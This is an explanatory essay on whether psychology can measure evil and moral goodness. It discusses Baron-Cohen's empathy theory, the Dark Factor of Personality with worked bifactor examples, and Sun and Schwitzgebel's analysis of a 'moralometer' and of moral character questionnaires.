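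This split is meant to account for cruelty that takes insight. A blackmailer, for example, has to know what his victim is most ashamed of. Charlotte Moore explained in her Spectator review of the book that Baron-Cohen's psychopath knows he is hurting someone but lacks the emotional response. A researcher looking for dangerous people would need to score the two parts separately, because a single empathy score could make a psychopath look ordinary.

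Sadists fit the theory less well. A man who enjoys his victim's fear does respond to it emotionally. Baron-Cohen can say that the man lacks affective empathy only because the definition requires an "appropriate" emotion, and pleasure is not one. But which emotions are appropriate is a moral question, so empathy defined this way is a thick concept. Suppose a woman is delighted to see a war criminal humiliated in court. On this definition, whether she lacks empathy depends on whether she ought to feel sorry for him.

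### Harmless people with little empathy

Baron-Cohen says that cruelty always involves zero empathy, but that zero empathy doesn't always lead to cruelty. He calls psychopaths and people with borderline personality disorder "zero negative". He calls autistic people "zero positive", because they struggle with empathy but are often very good at finding patterns and rules.

According to Baron-Cohen, autistic people are no more cruel than anyone else. Many avoid company because they find other people confusing, and many are mortified to learn that they have hurt someone. Some work out their own strict moral code, based on fairness and honesty.

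He says both parts of empathy may be impaired in some autistic people. If such a person is harmless, something other than empathy must keep them from harming others, most likely their moral code. A full account of malevolence would then have to explain what has happened to the psychopath's moral code as well as to his feelings.

The claim that cruelty always involves zero empathy is also hard to test. In the interview, Baron-Cohen lists ideology and obedience to authority among the causes of low empathy, and mentions ordinary Nazis who said they were following orders. This lets the theory cover Arendt's indifferent official. But if an official is kind to his family and neighbours, and his cruelty at work is the only evidence that his empathy failed there, the theory only redescribes the cruelty. To explain it, researchers would have to measure his empathy separately. *Zero Degrees of Empathy*,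 a review in Times Higher Education, accepts that calling cruel people evil explains little, but asks whether "empathy erosion" explains any more.

Baron-Cohen's proposal also leaves out how badly the victim suffers, which philosophers include in evil, and it casts doubt on whether the wrongdoer is to blame. He compares a violent person whose empathy circuit has failed to a diabetic whose thirst comes from low insulin, and asks in what sense the violent person is responsible, though he still wants to keep the legal system's rules about guilt. Nearly every philosopher's definition of evil requires the wrongdoer to be culpable, so a condition that excuses people can't be the same thing as evil.

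### Are less empathetic people more aggressive?

People with less empathy tend to be only slightly more aggressive, which suggests that low empathy is not the main cause of cruelty. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined 106 results from published and unpublished research on adults, including students and criminals, and found an overall correlation of −.11. The correlation was a little stronger for verbal aggression (−.20) than for physical (−.12) or sexual aggression (−.09).

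A correlation of −.11 means that empathy accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in aggression. If both follow a bell curve, between 53 and 54 of every 100 people in the less empathetic half of the population would also be in the more aggressive half, compared with 50 if the two traits were unrelated. Vachon and his colleagues found this surprising because many treatments for aggressive offenders try to teach empathy.

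*The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) combines 38 studies with 6,631 participants. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than non-offenders on cognitive empathy, but only 0.19 lower on affective empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-offender would have more cognitive empathy than a randomly chosen offender about 62 percent of the time, and more affective empathy about 55 percent of the time. From Baron-Cohen's description of psychopaths, one would expect the larger gap to be in affective empathy.

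He has some good replies. Most offenders are not psychopaths, and most aggression isn't the kind of cruelty people call "evil". Studying drunks who get into fights outside bars tells us little about torturers. The research on aggression also relied heavily on a few questionnaires in which people rate their own empathy in general, and these can't detect a brief failure of empathy in the heat of the moment.

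These replies defend the theory against the weak correlations but offer no better evidence for it. A lack of feeling for victims probably matters in some of the worst crimes, but the research gives no reason to replace the concept of evil with it.

### The dark traits

Other psychologists split malevolence into several traits. In 2002, Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy into what became known as the Dark Triad. Researchers later added everyday sadism to make a Dark Tetrad. *Short Dark Tetrad* (2026), a study of a Polish questionnaire for these four traits, explains that researchers usually examine them at a subclinical level, as ordinary differences between people rather than psychiatric diagnoses.

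The list kept growing, and by 2018 one research team was using nine traits. The definitions below draw on the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* and the team's papers. The last column paraphrases statements from the questionnaires listed in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality* (Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021).

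| Trait | Meaning | A high scorer agrees that |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism | Excessive concern with one's own advantage | getting ahead means cutting some corners |
| Machiavellianism | Cynical, calculated manipulation | clever manipulation is a good way to get things |
| Moral disengagement | Acting unethically without feeling distress | exaggerating one's credentials is hardly wrong |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance | he must be special, since people say so |
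| Psychological entitlement | A lasting sense of deserving more than others | he is more deserving than other people |
| Psychopathy | Callousness combined with poor self-control | he can be mean |
| Sadism | Hurting or demeaning others for pleasure | it would be exciting to hurt people |
| Self-interest | Pursuing money, status and recognition | he looks forward to praise |
| Spitefulness | Harming others even at a cost to oneself | some suffering is a fair price for seeing others punished |

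The dark traits describe malevolent people in more detail than "low empathy" does, and they include the sadist's pleasure in others' suffering. But people who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others. If one study links Machiavellianism to lying and another links psychopathy to lying, both results may reflect what the two traits have in common.

Researchers therefore began to look for what the traits share. Some called it "evil", though in quotation marks, as in *Unpacking more "evil"*, a paper by Book, Visser and colleagues (2016) on the core of the Dark Tetrad.

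### The Dark Factor

Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed in 2018 that a single disposition, which they named the Dark Factor of Personality (D), gives rise to all the dark traits. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) repeats their definition of D as the general tendency to pursue one's own benefit while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that serve to justify this.

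The benefit can be money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority. The three verbs in the definition describe different people. One person may hardly notice the harm he does, which the team associates with psychopathy. Another may notice it and not care, as a Machiavellian would, and a third may want the harm for its own sake, as a sadist does. The justifying beliefs also vary. One person thinks his group deserves more than others, while another thinks stupid people deserve to be exploited.

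Moshagen's team modelled D on *g*, the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general ability that contributes to all of them. Similarly, the team regards each dark trait as a particular expression of D. This is a reflective model because the team assumes that D causes people's answers.

In one of the team's first samples, 1,261 people in Germany responded to 93 statements from the nine questionnaires in 2014, and 470 of them did so again in 2018. Their rankings on D were quite stable over the four years. Once the researchers knew a person's D, the separate traits rarely improved their predictions of that person's behavior.

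### A bifactor model in numbers

To separate D from the individual traits, the team used a bifactor model, which divides each answer into three parts:

answer = general part + specific part + error.

The general part of every answer comes from D. Answers to statements about the same trait, such as narcissism, also share a specific part that is unrelated to D. Error covers everything else, including careless reading.

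Suppose a questionnaire has nine statements, three each about manipulation, grandiosity and callousness, and the answers are each standardised to a variance of 1. Suppose also that every answer has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on the specific factor for its group, where a loading is the strength of the link between an answer and a factor.

A factor's squared loading is the share of an answer's variance that the factor explains. The general factor therefore explains 36% of the variance in each answer and the specific factor explains 16%, which leaves 48% as error.

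Adding up the nine answers changes these shares. The general parts all rise and fall together, so their loadings add up before squaring:

(9 × 0.6)² = 29.16.

The specific parts rise and fall together only within a group of three. Each group contributes (3 × 0.4)² = 1.44, so the three groups contribute 4.32. The errors are unrelated to one another and contribute 9 × 0.48 = 4.32. The variance of the total score is therefore 29.16 + 4.32 + 4.32 = 37.8, and the general share is

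29.16 / 37.8 = 0.77.

The same method gives the shares for the three statements about one trait. The percentages are rounded.

| Source of the differences between people | One answer | Total for one trait | Total for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 36% | 53% | 77% |
| Specific factors | 16% | 24% | 11% |
| Error | 48% | 24% | 11% |

More than half of a score for "grandiosity" on this questionnaire would come from the general factor, and less than a quarter from what is specific to grandiosity. The general factor accounts for only about a third of any one answer, but adding up the answers magnifies what they share.

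Moshagen's team usually reports a different figure, the general factor's share of the common variance, which leaves out error. In the example this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent. D can therefore explain most of the common variance without explaining most of the variance in people's answers.

### Making a shorter questionnaire

The 93 statements measured D imperfectly. About a quarter had little to do with D, and only ten were worded so that agreement meant a lower score. People who tend to agree with everything would therefore have scored too high on D.

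Moshagen and colleagues started again with 184 statements about 12 traits. They dropped self-interest, because wanting praise or a good salary rarely hurts anyone, and added greed, self-centredness and two forms of amoralism, one brutal and one arising from frustration. They set up a website where people who had read about D in the news could find out their own score. While the team was choosing statements, nearly 159,000 visitors gave usable answers, each to a random selection of the statements. Four more samples brought the total above 165,000 people.

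In the first round, the team removed 27 statements that were only weakly related to the total and wrote five new ones about impulse control. It then cut the remaining 162 statements to 118 by removing near-duplicates and those with low loadings. Next, a computer program tried many combinations and kept the ones that did best on several criteria, such as a strong link to D and similar results for men and women. The team used these results to choose 70 statements, half of them worded in reverse, and then made shorter versions with 35 and 16 statements.

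| Version | Alpha | Correlation between scores about five weeks apart | Correlation with the 70-item version |
|---|---|---|---|
| D70 | .97 | .95 | – |
| D35 | .95 | .93 | .98 |
| D16 | .91 | .90 | .95 |

These figures are very good, although only 77 people took the questionnaire twice. The correlations in the last column are partly automatic, because every statement in the short versions is also in the long one.

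The team also tested whether high scorers behave worse. In one task, 498 people tossed a coin twice, unobserved, and could skip boring work if they reported two heads. An honest person has a one-in-four chance of two heads, so researchers can estimate how many people cheated without knowing who did. For example, if 40 percent of a group reported two heads, about 25 percent would have actually tossed them and the other 15 percent would have lied.

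In two further tasks, 537 people divided money between themselves and a stranger. The first task measured how much they kept, and the second measured whether they would give up some of their own money to leave the stranger with less. The table shows how strongly D was linked to these and other measures. The ranges cover the three versions of the questionnaire.

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with D |
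|---|---|
| Cheating about the coin | .34 |
| Selfish division of money | .43 |
| Paying to make a stranger worse off | .22 |
| Crimes and similar acts that people admitted | .32 to .37 |
| Aggression, by questionnaire | .65 to .67 |
| Lack of empathy, by questionnaire | .31 to .37 |
| Belief that life is a ruthless competition | .91 to .93 |

The first three figures come from the 70-item version and are the most impressive because real money or effort was at stake, but they are modest. D accounts for about 12 percent of the differences in cheating and 5 percent of those in the sadistic use of money. The much higher correlation with aggression is between two questionnaires, and someone who admits to vengeful thoughts on one will probably admit to them on the other.

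A lack of empathy makes up only a small part of D, even in people who score high on it. By contrast, the last row suggests that a person's D score is almost the same thing as a belief that life is ruthless competition. The team takes this as support for its theory, since such beliefs help to justify bad behaviour. It could also mean that the questionnaire measures people's opinion of the world nearly as much as their readiness to harm others.

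### What is left of the separate traits

In the bifactor model of the 70 statements, D accounted for 85 percent of the common variance. Once D was removed, six traits had nothing measurable left: egoism, Machiavellianism, moral disengagement, entitlement, psychopathy and spitefulness.

The result for psychopathy is partly due to the team's removal of several statements about taking risks, which were only loosely related to the total score. The team argues that impulsiveness isn't malevolent in itself, and advises researchers studying psychopathy to use a proper psychopathy scale. The omission can matter, because in an experiment that Moshagen and colleagues cite, all three Dark Triad traits predicted cheating when people were unlikely to get caught, but only psychopathy predicted it when punishment was likely.

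D, the common core of dark traits, did not fully account for sadism or the brutal form of amoralism. What it left unexplained may only reflect similar wording among the questionnaire items. But pleasure in harm is one of the main candidates for what makes an act evil, so a researcher studying evil would have a reason to measure sadism separately even if she already knew everyone's D score.

Recent papers also suggest that the separate traits remain useful. *Common and distinct morphometric correlates of the Dark Triad traits* (2026) cites research in which D captured the socially harmful aspects of the Dark Triad, while narcissism and psychopathy kept distinct features. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* (2026), a review of research on prisoners, reports that each trait predicts different kinds of antisocial behaviour. A prison psychologist may therefore learn more from a profile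 of the separate traits than from a single D score.

The number of parts has changed more than the general factor has. Moshagen's group began with nine specific traits, moved to 12, and by 2021 preferred five themes: callousness, deceitfulness, narcissistic entitlement, sadism and vindictiveness.

### An old trait with a new name?

The HEXACO model describes personality with six broad traits, including Honesty-Humility. People low in Honesty-Humility flatter others to get favours, cheat when they can get away with it, and think they deserve special treatment. Some psychologists concluded that low Honesty-Humility was the core of the Dark Triad, and one team estimated that the two share up to 90 percent of their variance. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026) notes that other researchers prefer low Agreeableness, a trait in the rival Big Five model.

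Horsten, who has written several papers defending D, opens her dissertation with the objection, in the form of William of Ockham's rule that nobody should assume more things than necessary (Horsten, 2023).

In four studies with more than 2,500 participants, Horsten and colleagues found that D and low Honesty-Humility share about 66 percent of their variance, but they deny that the two are the same. Foot length and body weight are different things, yet they overlap about as much, with a correlation of .82 in men. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a ruler and a scale measure obviously different things, while D and Honesty-Humility are both measured by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves.

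The better argument for distinguishing D from low Honesty-Humility concerns their content. One statement used to measure D is about paying a small sum to see a disliked classmate fail an exam, which greed alone would not explain. D also includes cynical beliefs about other people and a lack of concern for them, which the HEXACO model either leaves out or puts under other traits. As expected, D accounted for distrust and lack of empathy better than low Honesty-Humility did, while low Honesty-Humility was better at accounting for pretentiousness.

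Horsten and colleagues also report that D predicted people's dark traits four years later better than Honesty-Humility did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they calculated D from the same nine questionnaires that people filled in again in 2018, but measured Honesty-Humility with ten separate statements. People who agree with a statement once will often agree with it again, which gave D an advantage.

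*Examining the conceptual and empirical distinctiveness of Agreeableness and "dark" personality items* considers whether Agreeableness, as existing models of normal personality define it, already captures what D measures. *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat*, by contrast, treats the Dark Tetrad as low Agreeableness plus other features, including enjoyment of other people's suffering.

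D and its rivals seem to be different combinations of mostly the same traits. A psychologist who includes spite and contempt for victims will get something like D, and one who leaves them out will get something closer to low Honesty-Humility. The data can show how much these combinations overlap, but psychologists decide what to include before they measure that overlap.

### Did the researchers build the factor themselves?

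A related worry is that D appears because psychologists chose statements that would produce it. Suppose the nine-statement questionnaire had also included three statements about impulsiveness, each loading 0.2 on the general factor and 0.6 on a specific one. The general factor would then have accounted for 57 percent of the common variance instead of 69 percent, although people's personalities would have been the same.

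Moshagen and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably helped to make the specific traits look so small. They argue that D doesn't depend on any particular statements, because measuring it with random subsets of their original pool gave nearly the same results each time. This shows that no single questionnaire created the factor. But every subset came from a pool of statements about unpleasant attitudes, so the test can't show whether the pool was a sensible choice.

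*On the (number of) aversive traits*, a paper on how many dark traits a researcher needs to approximate D, separates the aversive part of each trait from the rest. Psychopathy, for example, combines meanness with poor self-control, and only the meanness counts as aversive. This distinction is reasonable but partly moral, because someone has to decide that meanness is objectionable in itself and impulsiveness is not.

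### Does the model fit too easily?

Bifactor models often fit data better than their rivals, partly because they have more parameters to estimate. For the nine-statement questionnaire, a model with three correlated traits and no general factor has 21 parameters, while a bifactor model has 27 for the same data. The extra parameters help it fit accidental patterns as well as real ones. *Measuring the dark triad* (2025) says that the bifactor model is appealing because it matches the idea of a dark core, but that psychometricians are still arguing about its problems.

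Moshagen and colleagues reply that this choice hardly affects the general factor. They could instead have used a stricter model, in which D influences the traits and the traits influence the answers, but the general factor in that model is usually almost identical.

Neither model shows that the dark traits all have a single cause. The traits could also reinforce one another. A greedy man might lie to get what he wants, begin to assume that everyone else lies too, and stop caring what happens to them. If this happened often enough, greed, deceit and callousness would go together, and a general factor would appear in the data without a common cause. The German study is some evidence for the team's view, because D predicted later changes in the individual traits. But its measure of D was built from those traits, so it can't rule out that they reinforce one another.

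### Self-reports, and people in different countries

D scores depend on people admitting their faults, which a skilled manipulator applying for a job won't do. Anonymous visitors to a website have less reason to lie, though some may enjoy getting a high score. The coin and money tasks are the best response to this objection because they show that questionnaire answers are related to behaviour. Moshagen and colleagues also recommend asking people who know the respondent.

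Self-reports are an even bigger problem in comparisons between countries. In *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in dark personality across countries*, Zettler, Lilleholt and colleagues (2025) compared D scores with levels of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence. According to the University of Copenhagen's *"Dark" personality thrives in societies with corruption and inequality*, their comparison of 183 countries used answers from 1.8 million people, and their comparison of American states used answers from 144,000. They used figures on social conditions from about 20 years earlier to make it less likely that dark personalities had caused those conditions.

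Average D was higher in places where conditions had been worse. University of Copenhagen (2025) reports higher scores in Indonesia and Mexico than in Denmark and New Zealand, and higher scores in Louisiana and Nevada than in Utah and Vermont. Zettler's explanation is that people who see others break rules without consequences learn to think of themselves first. The university calls the relation moderate, while BBC Science Focus' *These are the countries with the darkest personalities, according to science* calls it small but statistically significant.

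The study doesn't establish this explanation, though it is plausible. A country that was corrupt 20 years ago is often still corrupt, so the time gap separates cause and effect less well than it seems to. Something earlier, such as a civil war, could have shaped both the institutions and the people.

The statements may also mean different things in different places. A shopkeeper who has to pay bribes may agree that one has to cut corners to get ahead because that is true where he lives. His answer raises his D score, although he might be as kind as a Danish shopkeeper who has never had to pay a bribe. D is closely linked to seeing life as a ruthless competition, so scores could differ between countries partly because life really is more ruthless in some of them.

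### Why a common factor isn't evil

Even if every technical objection failed, D would still not be evil in the narrow sense. Factor analysis can show what a set of answers have in common, but not whether that thing is good or bad. The researchers made that judgment when they collected statements about cruelty and greed, and readers usually agree because cruelty and greed are bad.

The name "dark" adds nothing to the evidence either. Half of the statements in the 70-item version are worded so that agreement lowers the score. If the team had reversed the scoring, the same data would have produced a "light factor" with the same correlations but opposite signs. Saying that psychologists had discovered goodness would have been as hasty as saying that they have discovered evil.

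D also covers far too much. Taking the last seat from a tired stranger and murdering a relative for an inheritance both put one's own benefit ahead of someone else's, and the definition sets no minimum for how serious the harm must be. A high scorer agreed with more of the statements, or agreed more strongly, than other people did. The questionnaire has no cutoff between unpleasant and evil people, and someone with a very high score may never have seriously harmed anybody.

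D comes a little closer than a test of cruelty alone would to Haybron's idea of an evil person, who has no good side. To get the highest score, someone would have to reject every decent attitude on the list and accept every nasty one. Below that score, a man who is moderately selfish towards everyone can have the same D score as one who is devoted to his friends and merciless to strangers.

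## Measuring how good a person is overall

Someone can score low on the Dark Factor by rejecting a list of nasty attitudes, without ever having helped anybody. To compare people's overall goodness, a researcher would have to measure virtues as well as vices and combine the scores.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls an instrument that measures a person's overall goodness a "moralometer". *An Accurate Moralometer Would Be So Useful... but Also Horrible?* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes an imaginary cheap device that shows deep red when pointed at Hitler and bright green when pointed at a saint. Schwitzgebel had been writing pessimistic notes on the idea since 2021, and he invited Jessie Sun, whose research relies on ratings of moral character, to work on them with him as a partial opponent. She is still more optimistic than he is. Schwitzgebel (2025) says that, as far as he knows, nobody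 had tried to study the obstacles systematically before.

In *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, a manuscript revised in May 2025, Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025) ask what it would take to say correctly which of two people is more moral. They set four conceptual requirements:

1. There are general facts about how moral people are.
2. The measure correctly identifies which traits or acts are good and which are bad.
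3. It gives them the right weights.
4. It applies clearly and consistently to different people, groups and times.

### Flexible and fixed measures

A flexible measure lets respondents decide what "moral" means. The simplest is the question "How moral is this person?", with a scale from 0 (completely immoral) to 100 (morally perfect). People can answer it about themselves or a friend.

A fixed measure uses criteria and weights that researchers chose in advance. They might average a person's scores for compassion, honesty, fairness and loyalty, or combine how much meat the person eats, how he treats the environment and how much he gives to charity. Under the second scheme, a butcher who sees nothing wrong with eating meat would still lose points for eating it. Researchers can also combine fixed weights with judges' own standards, for example by giving four virtues equal weight but letting each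 judge decide what counts as fair or loyal.

### Are there general facts about who is good?

Moral relativists think that different things are moral for different groups. Particularists think that what is right often depends on details of the situation that no rule could list in advance, and moral sceptics think there are no moral facts. If an extreme version of any of these views is true, no moralometer could work. Sun and Schwitzgebel assume that the extreme versions are false, because those versions would mean that genocide doesn't deserve universal condemnation.

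Moderate versions are harder to dismiss. The age of sexual consent is 16 in Cuba and 18 in Turkey, and there may be no fact about which is more correct. Giving away a $100 windfall is usually generous, but it is less admirable if the donor's children need dental work. A fixed measure would miss this, and so would a judge from far away, but a neighbour who knew the family could take it into account.

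Sun and Schwitzgebel allow that goodness could be a formative summary, like socio-economic status, rather than a single disposition. They start from the causal definition of validity, which no such summary can meet, but they could accept a weaker standard for the total. A person's honesty may cause her answers about honesty, and her compassion may cause her answers about compassion. The researcher could then defend the total as a useful summary.

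### Choosing the right traits

Researchers could leave the choice of traits to each judge, follow common sense, or adopt an ethical theory.

There is some agreement about which traits matter morally. When students at two American universities rated the moral importance of various personality traits, the two groups' results correlated .98, with compassion, honesty and fairness near the top and sociability and creativity near the bottom. As with the state averages for depravity, this doesn't show that the students within each group agreed. *What traits make someone morally exceptional?* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports a study by William Fleeson and colleagues that also found a surprising level of agreement about traits such as empathy and guilt-proneness.

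Judges who agree that fairness matters can still disagree about what is fair. Campaigners for and against abortion may each consider themselves highly moral and the other side immoral. Eichmann seems to have thought highly of the character of his fellow Nazis, so he would have given them excellent scores on a measure that let judges apply their own moral standards.

Common sense evens out such individual oddities, but not the mistakes of a whole society. Most people once accepted slavery and thought women should not vote. The right ethical theory might avoid those mistakes, but philosophers who have spent their lives studying ethics don't agree on which theory is right.

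A moral theory can also produce scores that few people would recognise as measuring morality. On a strict utilitarian scale, a parent should give $20,000 to the global poor rather than spend it on a child's college tuition. A man who is horrible to everyone around him but saves two lives a year through donations ranks above one who is very kind to his family and gives nothing. Even if the theory is correct, psychologists could learn little from such scores about whom people admire or blame, or when they feel guilty.

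Common sense seems the most workable choice for research, provided the researcher says whose common sense she used.

### Weighing one virtue against another

Two goods are incommensurable if there is no fact about how to weigh them against each other. A $20 bill is worth exactly two $10 bills, but there may be no such exchange rate between virtues. Sun and Schwitzgebel ask whether Tara, who is stingy but fair, is more moral than Nicholle, who is generous but plays favourites. They also compare Anika, who kills a dog, with Nathan, who fails to prevent the deaths of two.

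Classical utilitarians can in principle measure how good a person is overall, because they judge every act by the pleasure and pain it causes. In practice they would have to trace each act's consequences indefinitely. In the television comedy *The Good Place*, for example, a man loses four points for giving his grandmother roses, because workers in bad conditions picked them, the growers used toxic pesticides, and the profits went to a racist billionaire.

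Sun and Schwitzgebel take the moderate view that people can be ranked by overall goodness in extreme cases, but close comparisons may have no answer. Health and money, like virtues and vices, have no exact exchange rate, yet most people would accept a scratched finger for a million dollars. Similarly, Stalin was clearly worse than Martin Luther King, even if Stalin had some virtues and King had some vices.

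In the earlier example of honesty and kindness, suppose that any weight for honesty between 40 and 60 percent is reasonable and that none of these weights is better than another. One person then ranks above another only if she scores higher at every weight in the range. The table adds a new person, E, to the original three.

| Person | Honesty | Kindness | Score with honesty at 40% | Score with honesty at 60% |
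|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| E | 9 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

B beats A at one end of the range of weights and loses at the other, so neither ranks above the other. E beats B at both ends, and therefore everywhere in between. A plain profile could not have ranked E above B, because B is slightly kinder. This method ranks more pairs than a profile does, but fewer than a composite score. Someone still has to justify the limits of 40 and 60 percent, but that is easier than justifying a single exact weight.

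### The same standard for everyone

People who agree on all the facts about two individuals can still disagree about which one is the better person. Sun and Schwitzgebel imagine two judges, Ishtpreet and Barny, who rate Abigail and Chien-Ho. Abigail is fairer and more compassionate, while Chien-Ho is purer and has more respect for authority. Ishtpreet cares only about compassion and fairness, but Barny cares equally about all four virtues. The scores below are invented to show how the two judges can reach opposite rankings.

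| | Abigail | Chien-Ho |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | 7 | 6 |
| Respect for authority | 2 | 7 |
| Purity | 2 | 7 |
| Ishtpreet's average (compassion and fairness) | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Barny's average (all four) | 4.75 | 6.5 |

Sun and Schwitzgebel assume that all four virtues count equally, which makes Barny right. In a real study, a researcher who saw only the two overall ratings would not know that the judges had used different standards. She could ask the judges to explain their ratings, but people are not always aware of what influenced them.

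A fixed measure applies the same criteria to everyone, but the same act can have a different moral meaning for different people. A $10 donation is a much greater sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Criteria that omit religious devotion or sexual purity would also leave out much of what some communities mean by a good person.

The table condenses Sun and Schwitzgebel's own judgement of how serious each problem is.

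| What the measure needs | Flexible | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Some moral facts exist | probably satisfied | probably satisfied |
| They hold across groups and situations | significant difficulty | major difficulty |
| The right traits count | major difficulty | major difficulty |
| The traits form a whole and can be weighed | major difficulty | major difficulty |
| It is clear what is being measured | major difficulty | probably satisfied |
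| It matches people's own idea of morality | significant difficulty | major difficulty |

They conclude that a purely flexible measure of how good people really are is untenable, and that a fixed one is better but would still not convince most theorists.

### Asking people about themselves

A researcher who met all four requirements would still need to find out how honest and kind people are. The easiest way is to ask them. People know more than anyone else about what they have done and why, but they also have the most reason to flatter themselves. In a 2014 study that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, prisoners rated themselves as kinder, more honest and more trustworthy than the average member of the community. Obeying the law was the only prosocial trait on which they did not rate themselves as better.

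If everyone exaggerated their own goodness by the same amount, researchers could still rank people correctly. But better people may exaggerate less. A man who knows little about sexism may be sure he is free of it, while a less sexist man who has thought about the subject notices traces of it in himself. The first man would then get the better score. Sun and Schwitzgebel call this a rating inversion and think it is a particular risk for moral traits, though nobody yet knows how common it is.

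People also describe themselves more favorably when something depends on their answers. In a 2017 study, people who took a personality test as part of a job application scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on fairness than people who took it for research. If scores follow a bell curve, the average applicant scored higher than about 80 percent of the research group.

### Moral character questionnaires

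The Moral Character Questionnaire, which Michael Furr and colleagues published in 2022, measures both specific virtues and overall moral character. It has 30 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most of them cover six virtues: compassion, honesty, fairness, loyalty, respect and purity. The rest form a global scale, with statements such as "I am not a particularly virtuous person" that don't specify what being moral involves. Ağbuğa and Ağbuğa (2026), in *Reliability and Validity Study of the Turkish Version of Moral Character Questionnaire*, explain that Furr's team offers the global scale to researchers who would rather not take a position on what morality consists of.

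Ağbuğa and Ağbuğa gave a translation to 492 university students in Turkey. Scores on the global scale correlated .35 to .41 with scores on the six virtues, so the students' ratings of how moral they were accounted for at most 17 percent of the variance in their scores on any one virtue. Measurement error partly explains why the correlations weren't higher, but some students probably also had other virtues in mind when they rated themselves as moral.

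Answers to the Turkish version formed the expected seven groups only after the researchers made some changes. One of the loyalty statements, about the importance of not betraying people, grouped with compassion. The researchers dropped it and four others, which left only two statements to measure loyalty. They also allowed for extra overlap between several similarly worded statements before the model fitted acceptably. They mention an Indonesian study that found a different structure, and a Chinese questionnaire that includes wisdom and filial piety, neither of which is on Furr's list.

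Other researchers use quite different instruments. In *Measuring Virtue in the Audit Society* (The Hedgehog Review), a critic who looked through the papers for a conference on measuring virtue wrote that most speakers were confident it could be done, but virtually no two used the same method or construct.

### Asking people who know them

People have more reason to flatter themselves than their acquaintances have to flatter them, so acquaintances' ratings offer a check on self-ratings. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues asked 173 students and local residents in North Carolina to rate themselves on an earlier, 41-statement version of the questionnaire. Then 493 of their relatives, friends and coworkers rated them on the same statements.

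| | Correlation between self and one acquaintance | Correlation between two acquaintances |
|---|---|---|
| Overall moral character | .36 | .24 |
| Temperance | .42 | .35 |
| Fairness | .30 | .20 |
| Moral concern | .28 | .21 |
| General morality | .26 | .15 |
| Honesty | .20 | .09 |
| Compassion | .15 | .22 |

People agreed most about temperance, perhaps because friends can see how much someone eats and drinks. Two acquaintances of the same person agreed least about that person's honesty, which is hard to judge because good liars don't get caught. People agreed least with their acquaintances about their own compassion.

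Helzer and colleagues argue that judges with different biases would not agree at all unless they were noticing something real in the person. To check whether the judges agreed just because some people are better liked and their friends rate them highly on everything, the team asked acquaintances how much they liked the person. Agreement was almost the same after accounting for liking.

The agreement is better than chance but weak. If ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of .24 means that two acquaintances would agree on whether someone is in the top or bottom half of the population about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they guessed. Acquaintances' overall ratings correlated at .36 among the local residents but only .08 among the students, which is too low to distinguish from chance. Many of the students' raters were parents or friends from home, who knew them in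 very different settings.

A researcher can get a steadier result by averaging several acquaintances. The formula for alpha also works for raters, if *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With *r* = .24, three raters give a reliability of

(3 × .24) / (1 + 2 × .24) = .49,

and it would take 13 to reach .80. Few people could name 13 acquaintances who know them well and would all fill in a questionnaire about their morals.

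Averaging doesn't remove biases that the raters share. In Helzer's study, acquaintances rated people more highly than those people rated themselves on every trait except compassion. People usually choose raters who like them, and raters may feel mean or disloyal if they criticise a friend. Sun and Schwitzgebel say the ideal judge would know someone well without particularly liking them, but such judges are hard to find.

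*Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports that people in pairs who knew each other well tended to assume that the other person's character resembled their own, though they still judged it with reasonable accuracy. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*, says that impressions of moral character were highly idiosyncratic among the 458 people Pringle and colleagues studied.

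### Watching what people do

A bank record that shows $2,000 in charitable donations is harder to dispute than a friend's opinion, but it doesn't show why someone gave the money. Many vegetarians, for example, avoid meat mainly for their own health. Psychologists often treat people as selfish if they keep money in an experiment instead of donating it. Yet in one study, 47 percent of online workers said that financial need, such as medical bills or unemployment, was their main reason for keeping a bonus.

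Behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. Hartshorne and May's 1928 study of honesty in children found that those who cheated on a test were only somewhat more likely to cheat at a game. The acts that would reveal the most about someone's morals, such as murder or donating a kidney, are too rare to distinguish between ordinary people. More common wrongs, such as adultery and tax evasion, happen in secret, and a researcher who tried to observe them might be acting unethically.

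Some researchers have had volunteers wear a recorder that captures short clips of their day, such as 30 seconds every ten minutes. Assistants then listen for moments when the wearer offers help, shows sympathy or is condescending. The method measures compassion better than honesty, since a lie often sounds like the truth. Even with three or four assistants per person, the assistants often agree only modestly.

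### Genes and brains

People can't fake their genes, but genetic scores predict very little about moral character. Sun and Schwitzgebel cite scores that predict 2 percent of the differences in self-reported callousness and 11 percent of those in self-reported empathy. Even for height, which is much easier to measure and more heritable, the figure is about 22 percent. A cruel man who reformed completely would also keep the same genetic score.

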